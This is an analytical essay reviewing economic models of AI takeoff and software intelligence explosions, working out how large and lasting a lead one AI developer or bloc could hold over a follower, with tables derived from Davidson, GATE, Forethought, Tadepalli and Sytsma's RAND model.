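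Davidson cautiously assumed that the efficiency of the algorithms that matter for AGI doubles every 2.5 years, though most measurements in particular fields showed algorithmic efficiency doubling every one to two years. A shorter doubling time would bring AGI two to five years closer and make takeoff faster. According to the slides, effective compute grew by about one order of magnitude a year over the previous decade, roughly twice the average rate before automation in Davidson's simple calculation.

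Spending has also risen sooner than one might expect from the model. In 2023 Davidson put annual investment in AI software and hardware in the tens of billions of dollars. *GATE* puts major AI firms' spending in 2024 at around $200 billion. If developers scale up spending before AI can automate 20 percent of tasks, AI reaches that milestone sooner, but they have less room to increase spending afterwards. Early investment could therefore make AGI arrive sooner but slow the takeoff.

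Both models put all AI progress on a single scale of effective compute. The *GATE* paper points out that one number can't capture both algorithms that reduce the compute needed for existing abilities and algorithms that make new tasks possible. It also cites research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. Under GATE's default settings, full automation needs 10^36.5 FLOP of effective compute. Longer thinking can supply at most 2.5 orders of magnitude of that and better software at most four, so the final training run needs at least 10^30 FLOP from hardware, which is within that range. If the limit is real, the leader could stall near the end of takeoff while followers catch up.

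Davidson's forecast covers a wider range than the model's. He gives a 10 percent chance that takeoff lasts less than about four months, mostly because a sudden advance might produce much of the capability gain at once, and a 10 percent chance that it lasts more than 20 years. The model leaves out delays in collecting data, deploying AI and moving people to new work, so he generally expects takeoff to take about 30 percent longer than it does in the model.

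### Where is the competitor?

Neither Davidson's model nor GATE has a second developer. The leader in Davidson's model is whoever carries out the largest training run, and everyone else only contributes to the totals for chips, money and research. Software is a single stock, so a discovery made anywhere immediately improves the largest run, which is equivalent to making all research public in the toy model.

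Davidson nevertheless expects takeoff speed to affect competition. The full *Takeoff speeds report* argues that a faster takeoff leaves less time for AI progress to spread around the world. Other things equal, that would mean fewer important developers and a higher chance that one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage. Davidson adds in the slides that a fast takeoff gives fewer early signs of what AI can do, so fewer companies and governments would get involved.

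These arguments are plausible, but no equation in the model represents them. In the toy model, the first argument held when the developers were equally fast and copying didn't speed up along with research, but not when the follower was slower and couldn't copy.

Davidson's model links speed to concentration in one place, the largest training run's share of the world's chips. Takeoffs of less than a year depend heavily on that share rising quickly. An increase from 1 percent to 10 percent adds an order of magnitude of compute, which is the entire distance in the aggressive case. The effect on competitors depends on where the chips come from. If the leader outbids other AI developers, the same purchase speeds up takeoff and slows the followers down. If the chips come from other uses, several developers could expand together, but only up to a point. Ten training runs could each use 10 percent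 of the world's chips at the same time, but only one could use 60 percent. The model includes only the largest run, so it doesn't distinguish between these cases.

GATE is further from a model of competition because its planner controls every chip on Earth. The *GATE* paper lists this as an important limitation. The model may get the pace of progress wrong because it assumes that a planner coordinates all investment, and it can't show how a dominant company might delay or rush a new system's release.

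The closest thing to diffusion in GATE is an optional setting called the R&D wedge. Companies tend to underinvest in research when competitors get some of the benefits, and the wedge makes the planner underinvest similarly. A higher setting slows progress for the whole world. But no competitor in the model receives the lost benefits, so the wedge captures how copying discourages research but not how it helps a follower catch up.

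### Reading off a gap by running a model twice

One can still use a model of a single developer to estimate a gap by running it twice, once with the leader's compute and once with the follower's. The capability gap in any year is the ratio of the two runs' effective compute, and the lead is the time between the two runs reaching the same level. GATE's online version lets users save runs and compare them side by side, and they can slow the second run by taxing chips or capping the size of training runs.

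Each run of GATE simulates the whole world, which makes it hard to represent a single competitor. A second run with fewer chips would describe a world with less compute, where the planner still controls every country's output. To represent a follower, the user would also have to scale down the economy, workforce and research budget. The AI Futures Project's model is easier to use for this purpose because it already describes the research of one leading company.

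The user also has to decide whether the follower gets the leader's software. Trying both options gives a range of results. If the two runs are completely separate, there is no diffusion, and the follower has to rediscover every algorithm itself. If the second run uses the first run's software, diffusion is complete and immediate.

We can calculate this by hand for Davidson's three cases if we assume that the follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute, so that it is one order of magnitude behind when the leader starts takeoff. The gap stays the same if they share software. If they use separate software, we assume the follower improves its algorithms half as fast as the leader. In Davidson's median case, software supplies 0.8 of the 1.3 orders of magnitude gained each year, and the table uses the same proportion for all three cases. It also assumes that speeds are constant and that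 each order of magnitude raises the share of tasks AI can automate by the same amount.

| Davidson's case | Leader's takeoff | Lead with shared software | Tasks follower's AI can do when leader's can do all | Lead with separate software | Tasks follower's AI can do when leader's can do all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 6 months | 6 months | 20% | 11 months | Under 20% |
| Median | 2.7 years | 9 months | 77% | 2.3 years | 52% |
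| Conservative | 16 years | 2 years | 90% | 10 years | 65% |

Faster takeoffs come with shorter leads in both versions, because a developer that gains effective compute faster needs less time to make up a tenfold difference. Yet the follower is in the worst position in the fastest takeoff. With shared software, the follower in that takeoff is only six months behind, but its AI has only just reached the first milestone when the leader's AI can do everything. In the conservative case, the follower is two years behind, but its AI can already automate 90 percent of tasks by then.

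This difference comes from the distance between the milestones. A tenfold advantage in compute covers the whole distance in the aggressive case and only an eighth of it in the conservative one. If a small increase in compute separates modest AI from AGI, even a small advantage in compute matters a great deal. This is true at any speed, since doubling the speed over the same distance halves the lead when software is shared but leaves the follower's share of tasks unchanged.

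The choice about software matters most when takeoff is slow, because a follower with worse research then has much longer to fall behind. This choice changes the lead by five months in the aggressive case and by eight years in the conservative one. Neither Davidson's model nor GATE can narrow that range, since neither has an equation for copying between developers.

The method has other weaknesses. It assumes that both developers need the same effective compute to reach AGI, though a follower could have better data for some tasks. Because the runs don't interact, the follower's purchases never raise the price of the leader's chips, and neither developer speeds up or slows down in response to the other. The tenfold ratio is also an input, and it should be larger in the aggressive case if fast takeoffs happen mostly when one developer has bought up the world's chips.

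### Does a longer takeoff give a follower time to build chips?

A follower with too few chips might hope for a slow takeoff, which would give it time to build more. The models include part of this argument. In Davidson's, world spending on computing doubles every three years after investors recognize AI's potential, an estimate based partly on how long it takes to build a chip factory. At that rate, spending grows by 12 percent over a six-month takeoff and about 40-fold over 16 years.

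GATE has a more detailed equation, in which chips cost more when the world adds them quickly. Let x be the number of chips added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. With the default settings, the average cost of those chips, relative to their price without any rush, is

((2x + 1)⁴ − 1) ÷ (8x).

Suppose a follower with its own chip industry wants ten times as much compute and must also replace the 30 percent of its chips that wear out each year. If it expands at a steady rate and chip technology stays the same, it pays about 71 times the normal price to finish in one year, 11 times to finish in three, and four times to finish in ten. The equation therefore represents the value of extra time well.

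Some delays are hard to avoid however much a company spends. The *GATE* paper cites a study of 635 chip factories, in which the average time from the start of construction to production ranged from 1.6 to 2.2 years across regions. Takeoff lasts 1.2 years or less in a fifth of Davidson's Monte Carlo runs, and in those runs a factory begun at the start of takeoff would probably produce nothing before the end.

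However, GATE applies the cost equation to the whole world's stock of chips. Applying it to one follower makes most sense for a country that can't import chips. A company that can buy them abroad would draw on the world's factories, so it could multiply its own small stock for much less than the equation implies.

The larger omission is that the leader can also build chips during a long takeoff. Davidson's equation has one growth rate for world spending, and GATE has one planner. If both developers expand at the same rate, a tenfold advantage remains tenfold whether takeoff lasts six months or 16 years. The leader might even expand faster, because it has the better AI and, in Davidson's model, AI can automate hardware research.

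The follower can catch up only if its compute grows faster than the leader's, an assumption the model's user has to add. Suppose the follower's compute is multiplied each year by 1.3 times as much as the leader's. A tenfold disadvantage then shrinks to 8.8-fold over a six-month takeoff and 4.6-fold over a three-year one, and it disappears after just under nine years. If the leader has that growth advantage instead, a longer takeoff widens the follower's disadvantage, which reaches 22-fold after three years.

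## What would a software intelligence explosion do to the gap between developers?

A software intelligence explosion would give a follower almost no time to build chips, because AI would improve faster and faster on hardware that developers already own. The gap would depend on how far behind the follower starts, how quickly software improves and how much further it can improve.

### Spare hardware and sudden takeoffs

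The idea that takeoff could be sudden because software had been holding AI back dates back to at least 2010. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, discussed a common argument that cheap, powerful computers would soon bring human-level AI. Their reply, which Sandberg (2010) summarised in *Why early singularities are softer*, depends on whether hardware or software is the last obstacle.

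If hardware is the last obstacle, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its developers can afford, leaving little for more copies, so takeoff will at first be only about as fast as hardware improves. If software is the last obstacle, hardware will keep improving for years while researchers look for the missing ideas. The developer that finds them can immediately run many copies of the AI, or faster and larger versions, and takeoff could be very sudden. Someone who expects the software to take a long time should therefore also expect a more sudden takeoff when it arrives.

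Sandberg expected a sharp takeoff to bring strong first-mover advantages and incentives to compromise on safety. He suggested preparing institutions that could limit arms races. However, if computing power is cheap everywhere, followers have spare hardware too, so spare hardware alone doesn't give the first mover an advantage. Followers lack only the leader's idea, and the leader's advantage lasts until they find or copy it.

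The contrast is also less sharp for modern AI, because training a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Forethought's Eth and Davidson estimated in March 2025 that the chips needed to train a frontier system could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that the number would rise to many millions within a few years. A developer could therefore have a large supply of AI researchers from the first day, even if hardware had been the last obstacle to building them.

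### When does progress accelerate?

A large supply of AI researchers speeds up progress once. As in the toy model, progress accelerates further only if r, the returns to software research, is above 1. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs.

Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. Two AIs need three months for the second doubling, and four AIs need four and a half months for the third, so progress slows down. In this example, r is about 0.6. If the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half, r is about 1.7, and the first three doublings take two months, one and a half months, and a little over one month. If software efficiency had no limit, the AI would become infinitely efficient after eight months.

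Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. Eth and Davidson cite Epoch AI's estimates of 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4) and 0.8 for computer chess. These figures cover only efficiency. After adding new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training run, they put r at roughly 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers also had more computing power for experiments each year, which would not be the case in a software intelligence explosion.

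Even when r is below 1, progress can be fast for a while. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year.

Eth and Davidson argue that r must fall as software approaches its limits, so an explosion is more likely if AI automates research soon. Shulman and Sandberg instead expected a sharper takeoff if AI came late. Both could be partly right, because waiting adds spare hardware but also uses up software improvements. Eth and Davidson address competition only briefly. They infer that a developer building superhuman AI very quickly might pull far ahead of the others at short notice, and suggest that developers would find it easier to agree on safety policies if each could be sure that nobody was doing this.

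### Forethought's simulation

In August 2025, Forethought's Davidson and Houlden turned the argument into a simulation. It starts when a developer first uses AI that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. The developer's stock of computing power then stays constant, and no human slows the work down for safety or legal reasons. Each doubling of software changes how long the next one takes:

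next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p measures the returns to parallel labour, as in the toy model. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had recently been doubling every three months, rather than the usual six, because they count a doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of useful research labour. After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, reaching zero at the limit of what software can do.

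The simulation draws four parameters independently from these ranges:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of normal AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

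The estimate of the initial speed-up is based largely on opinion. In one survey, five researchers guessed how much such AI would speed up AI progress as a whole. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times and implied a typical speed-up of about 10 times for software alone. When they estimated each source of improvement separately, their answers implied 28 times. A simple equation gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 to be cautious, partly because weaker AI systems might already have found the easiest improvements.

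They began with Epoch AI's estimate of r for image recognition, 1.4, and made five adjustments. They raised it to 2.8 to count better capabilities, then to 4 to count improvements after the main training run. They lowered it to 3 because computing power for experiments would not grow, then to 1.7 because researchers would have no new scale of hardware to invent algorithms for. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 because the returns would probably worsen before AI could automate research, which left 1.2.

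The distance to the limits of software is the most speculative parameter. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first such AI will take 100 to a million times as much computation as a human's lifetime of learning. They estimate that an ideal method, for example one with better-chosen data, could be 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than human learning. Together, these guesses give the 6 to 16 orders of magnitude mentioned earlier, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold growth in effective compute a year. They calculate p by multiplying two assumed values, 0.6 for the diminishing returns to parallel work and 0.5 for the contribution of thinking, as opposed to experiments.

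In 57 percent of runs, at least three years of normal AI progress happened within one year, and in 18 percent at least ten years did. Within four months, the figures were 41 percent and 12 percent. Normal progress includes both hardware and software gains, and software supplied about half of it, so three years of normal progress in the simulation requires six years' worth of software progress.

Adding the time needed to train new models left the chance of three years of progress at 57 percent. A second variant, which lets AI speed up research gradually before taking it over completely, raised that chance only slightly, to 59 percent, but raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17 percent to 32 percent. Because the second variant starts with less advanced software, Davidson and Houlden used more favourable returns and more distant limits for it.

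They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn readers not to trust the exact numbers. Their main conclusion is that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be three times as fast as normal and might be ten times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI.

### What would a lead be worth?

Like Eth and Davidson's model, the simulation has only one developer, so it doesn't predict a lead. But a follower on the same path stays the same number of months behind, so we can convert its lag into an amount of progress. We calculated the next table from Davidson and Houlden's results, assuming a steady pace.

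| Pace of AI progress | Share of runs at least this fast | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | – | 0.25 years | 0.5 years | 1 year |
| 3 years in one year | 57% | 0.75 years | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| 10 years in one year | 18% | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 10 years in four months | 12% | 7.5 years | 10 years or more | 10 years or more |

Three years of normal progress is a large gap. It took about that long to get from GPT-2, which could barely write coherent text, to the first ChatGPT, and another three years to get from there to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. To illustrate six years of normal progress, Davidson and Houlden use an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. It implies that 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, could become 30 million superintelligent AIs, each thinking 120 times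 as fast as a human.

As in the toy model, the link between speed and the capability gap follows from the simulation's structure, but the lead is an input. A faster explosion in the simulation doesn't make a three-month lead any more or less likely.

### How a limit on software lets the follower catch up

The table above covers only the fast part of the explosion. Afterward, as in the toy model, a shared ceiling lets an identical follower catch up. The table below shows how quickly this happens when Davidson and Houlden's equation is applied to two identical developers six months apart. All parameters have their median values except r, which starts at either 1.2 or 2.4. One year of normal progress equals eight doublings of software.

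| Months after the leader automates AI research | Gap if r starts at 1.2 | Gap if r starts at 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (follower automates AI research) | 2.4 years | 10 years |
| 9 | 2.4 years | 8 years |
| 12 | 1.9 years | 0.3 years |
| 18 | 0.9 years | 0.1 years |
| 24 | 0.5 years | under 0.1 years |

With the higher r, the leader makes about nine years of normal progress in less than four months, then almost stops. The follower does the same between months 6 and 10. The leader therefore has a very large advantage, but only for about six months, the length of its original lead. With the lower r, the gap is never more than about two and a half years, but it takes much longer to close.

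A faster explosion gives the leader a larger advantage that disappears sooner. Once the explosion is much shorter than the lead, speeding it up further barely changes the outcome, because the gap can't grow beyond the distance to the limits of software or last much longer than the lead. A developer with a three-month lead that got ten years of progress ahead would have about three months to use that advantage.

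The timing depends on how returns fall. Davidson and Houlden assume that r declines steadily, but say that returns could instead stay good until software is within one order of magnitude of its limits, or worsen much earlier. The gap would be larger and close more abruptly in the first case, and smaller in the second. A radically new approach could also raise the limits, and the gap would open again if only the leader found it.

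Some limits may be much closer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) describes temporary "growth spurts" in which AI speeds up only some parts of AI development. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips is already half as efficient as it could be, AI can at most double its efficiency. A developer that pulled ahead through this kind of work would soon run out of improvements, and the follower could make the same ones later.

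The gap closes completely only if the developers have the same amount of hardware. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would still have only a tenth of the leader's effective compute once both reached the limits of software. That would leave it about a year behind at the normal pace of progress.

A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would also take longer to make the same progress. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, it has a tenth as many AI researchers and a tenth as much computing power for experiments. With their value of 0.6 for returns to parallel work, its speed relative to the leader's is 0.1^0.6, or about 0.25. If r starts at 2.4, the leader makes four years of normal progress in 3.4 months, and a follower that started six months late finishes 16 months after the leader. If r starts at 1.2, the leader takes 10.5 months and the follower finishes 37 months after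 it. As in the toy model, a faster explosion leaves a shorter lead when the follower has fewer chips.

### Would developers run out of computing power for experiments?

The best-known objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A million brilliant AIs might spend most of their time waiting for results. Economists describe this constraint with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more research effort can make up for a fixed amount of computing power. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a fixed amount of computing power limits the speed of progress however many researchers a developer has.

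Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, replies to an earlier Epoch AI post that used an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing. Let K be computing power, L thinking and ρ (rho) a number that is negative when the two are complements. If they matter equally, then

pace of software progress = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Epoch AI's elasticity corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, with K fixed at 1, the pace can't exceed about six times today's, even with unlimited thinking. If ρ is −0.2, the maximum is 32 times. Software supplies only half of normal progress, so a six-month lead on fixed hardware would be worth at most about 1.5 years of normal progress in the first case and eight years in the second.

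Davidson thinks a sixfold maximum is implausibly low. Unlimited AI researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. Economists' estimates also come from workplaces where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. As software gets more efficient, the same chips can also run more experiments. Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so computing power would probably not hold back the early stages. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective compute could grow by at least five orders of magnitude within a year without more hardware.

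Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, and they looked at how far the companies shifted from staff to computing power in response. Their main estimate is 2.58, which means that thinking can easily replace computing power.

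Their second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. These runs have grown so quickly that each experiment has become more expensive relative to salaries. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra thinking would achieve nothing without more experiments.

The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio changed over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive.

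Davidson had already answered the argument behind the second version. Over the previous decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of nearly that size. If these experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, and Davidson argues that it didn't. This is good evidence against an absolute bottleneck but weaker evidence about an explosion, because total computing power was still growing throughout the decade.

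In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of AI companies' research input. They argue that if computing power stops growing and only the number of researchers increases, the effective r is a third of what past data suggest, which puts all their estimates of it below 1.

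Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller cut for the same reason, from 4 to 3. If they had divided by three, their remaining adjustments would have left r at about 0.5 instead of 1.2, and progress in a typical run would slow down from the start rather than accelerate.

Ho and Whitfill also point out errors that could make estimates of r too low. For example, AI companies borrow ideas from academic researchers, whose numbers have probably grown more slowly than the companies' own staff. They think analyzing past data statistically can teach us little more, and propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many improvements they find.

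This dispute affects the lead as well as the speed if the follower has fewer chips. In Whitfill and Wu's main equation, once AI does nearly all the thinking, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips has a tenth of the leader's research input at the same level of software. This is true whether the elasticity is high or low, so a bottleneck doesn't change the follower's speed relative to the leader's. But a bottleneck does slow the explosion, which gives the follower more time to fall behind.

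The second version instead counts how many experiments a developer can run at the size of its own largest training runs. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips that trains models a tenth as large can run as many of these experiments as the leader. If these experiments are the bottleneck, the follower's algorithms improve almost as fast as the leader's, and its lag in software hardly grows. The follower still has only a tenth of the hardware to run its algorithms on, and algorithms that work in small models might not work in large ones. A follower that trained models as large as the leader's could run only a tenth as many experiments and would fall behind.

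The elasticity might also change during the explosion. In a forum comment, Whitfill suggested that progress could accelerate for a while and then fizzle out once the elasticity fell below 1. For identical developers, this would have much the same effect as a nearby limit on software, because the leader would slow down first and the gap would then narrow.

### Do efficiency and capability both have to improve?

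All these models let large numbers of weak AI researchers replace a few excellent ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power.

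An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks very fast, but the tasks still done by humans hold research back. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow. Tadepalli calculates a separate r for each, and progress accelerates in the long run only if both are above 1.

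For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, about 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of research staff, about 0.86, both in logarithms. This gives an r of 1.07. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses data from the evaluation group METR, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled human. The length of the longest tasks that AI can complete half the time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. After removing the contribution of growing computing power, r for capability is 3.45.

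Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times. Both values of r were above 1 in 49 percent of draws, and the value for efficiency was the lower of the two in 80 percent. Tadepalli stresses that the 49 percent isn't a forecast, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published estimates. Those estimates differ greatly. One study puts efficiency growth that doesn't depend on the scale of training at only 0.09 a year. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens.

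Tadepalli acknowledges two large omissions in the paper. It leaves out computing power for experiments, so the 49 percent figure doesn't account for the bottleneck that worries Ho and Whitfill. It also treats AI with better research judgement than any human as merely more efficient, but some forecasters expect such judgement to drive the explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the process has already become self-sustaining. They estimate that this would require each one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, though it has been rising. If the figure is rising because AI is becoming more capable, the leader will reach 15 percent first. The leader's progress could then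 sustain its own acceleration while the follower still depended on adding chips and staff.

Tadepalli's distinction also matters for a developer's lead, although the paper models only one developer. Its equations imply that research output eventually becomes proportional to the number of chips when efficiency is the bottleneck, and to the number of human researchers when capability is the bottleneck, because humans then do the tasks that limit output.

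If efficiency is the bottleneck, a follower with as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of the chips improves its software about a quarter as fast, again using Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.6. If capability is the bottleneck, the follower eventually improves its software about as fast as the leader does. A country with many skilled researchers and few chips would therefore fall much further behind in an explosion limited by efficiency, the kind that Tadepalli's results make more likely.

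## What does a model with two competing blocs produce?

These models of a software explosion each describe a single developer. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND by Sytsma (2026), models two competitors, which are countries or blocs of countries, each with its own AI, hardware and capital. Its equations track the gaps between the leader and the follower rather than the level either has reached.

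Sytsma asks whether an early lead shrinks or grows once the circumstances that created it have passed. If it grows, the leader has a "decisive economic advantage", meaning that its gains lead to further gains and the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter. The term describes unequal resources and doesn't imply that the leader can coerce anyone.

### Three gaps that feed one another

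Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. A gap of 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much as the follower, and a gap of 4.6 means a hundred times as much, so doubling a gap squares the ratio. The technology gap measures how productive each bloc's AI is. The deployment gap measures how much AI each has put to work in its economy, and the hardware gap how much it has the chips and power to run. They change each year as follows:

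change in technology gap = φ + λx × technology gap + β × effective deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ξ + ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap − τ × hardware shortfall

change in hardware gap = ψ + μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

The hardware shortfall is the amount by which the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, or zero if it doesn't. When there is a shortfall, hardware "binds", and the effective deployment gap is only as large as the hardware gap, because developers learn nothing from AI they don't have the chips to run.

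| Symbol | Meaning | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 | Obsolescence of research; estimates of a software explosion |
| λz | The same for the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| λh | The same for the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time to build chip factories and data centres |
| β | How much deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
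| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| τ | Strength of the hardware bottleneck | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |
| μ | How much extra income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | Spending 0.3 to 10 percent of output on AI infrastructure |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary outside advantages in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 | No precedent |

A negative λ means that the follower tends to catch up. At −0.14, the technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. A positive λ means that the leader, by using its better AI for AI research, advances faster than the follower can catch up. λ therefore combines diffusion and the effect of AI on AI research, which the toy model kept separate.

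The income gap depends on capital as well:

income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + effective deployment gap)

Sytsma considers two extremes. With fast capital, investors immediately build more factories and equipment wherever productivity rises, and the income gap equals the technology gap plus the effective deployment gap. With slow capital, the full income gap takes years to appear.

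The main model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. In an appendix that relaxes this assumption, extra deployment adds less to output while people still do much of the work, but divergence remains possible.

### When does a lead feed on itself?

A lead can grow by itself in three ways. The simplest is a positive λx, which Sytsma treats as the sign of an intelligence explosion. If λx is negative, the lead can still grow through a loop between technology and deployment. Better AI leads to more deployment, and experience with deployed AI leads to better AI. When hardware is plentiful, this loop overcomes the follower's catch-up if

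β × ρ > λx × λz.

If λx is −0.15 and λz is −0.20, the right-hand side is only 0.03. Values of 0.18 for both β and ρ, which are near the bottom of their ranges, would be enough.

When hardware binds, wanting to deploy more AI makes no difference, so ρ drops out. The leader has to earn more, buy more hardware, run more AI and learn from it. This loop produces divergence if

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ).

The condition is harder to satisfy because μ is small. With λx = −0.15, λh = −0.24 and μ = 0.05, β would have to exceed 0.57.

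In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, the technology, deployment and hardware gaps all have a natural decay rate of 0.2, while β and ρ are both 0.9. The equations imply that the gaps would eventually double about once a year if hardware is plentiful, and about every four and a half years if hardware is the bottleneck. A chip shortage slows the leader, but the follower still falls further behind because the richer bloc can buy more chips.

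Slow capital leaves the first two conditions unchanged and mainly affects how quickly a technology gap becomes an income gap.

These conditions are the part of the report most likely to hold up. If they are met, an economy could pull away without AI that improves itself, even while its technology leaks to competitors. How likely that is depends on β, ρ and μ, and nobody has measured β or ρ.

### Four thousand runs

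Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, with 500 runs for each combination of head start and capital speed, drawing each parameter independently and uniformly from its range. The leader's outside advantages lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded.

Here, a head start means a period of outside help rather than a lead in months. Before any feedback, an average advantage of 0.5 a year makes the leader's technology about 13 percent better after three months and 2.7 times as good after two years. The equations contain no milestones or level of AI progress, so we can't use them to calculate how many months later the follower reaches the same capability.

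Sytsma counted a run as convergent if its parameters made the gaps shrink in the long run, and as divergent otherwise. The table shows separately the divergent runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

| Head start | Capital | Converges | Diverges, below 100-fold | Reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
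| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

About a fifth of the runs converge regardless of how long the head start is. A longer head start raises the share of runs that reach a hundredfold gap, because a larger initial gap takes less time to grow to that size.

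A hundredfold income gap after 20 years requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. Sytsma notes that with such a gap, a leader spending 10 percent of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income. The comparison assumes equal populations, because the model measures income per person.

In 28 percent of all runs, the blocs diverge without reaching the threshold. After 20 years, the leader's income in these runs averages only about 1.3 times the follower's. These runs count as decisive advantages only because the gap is still growing.

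The hundredfold gap was reached in 2,024 runs. In 1,942 of them, or 96 percent, λx was positive. The hardware loop accounted for another 80 and the deployment loop for only two, because growing deployment usually runs into a hardware shortage first. The leader took about ten years on average to reach the gap when λx was positive, and generally longer by the other routes.

### Could the follower still stop it?

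Sytsma then reran the trajectories that had reached a hundredfold gap, with the follower intervening once the leader's income was five times its own. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and construction. Its medium version cuts β and μ by 20 percent, raises τ by 40 percent, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. The other, "ecosystem containment", uses standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Its medium version cuts β by 10 percent and ρ by 20 percent, and lowers λz by 0.02. The weak version of each policy makes these changes half as large, and the strong version makes them one and a half times as large.

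| Policy | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided, positive λx | Hundredfold gap avoided, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

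When denial did not prevent a hundredfold gap, strong denial delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if λx was positive and 6.9 years if it was not. Sytsma concludes that an intelligence explosion is hard to stop once it has started, but that policy can still affect a lead built on deployment and investment.

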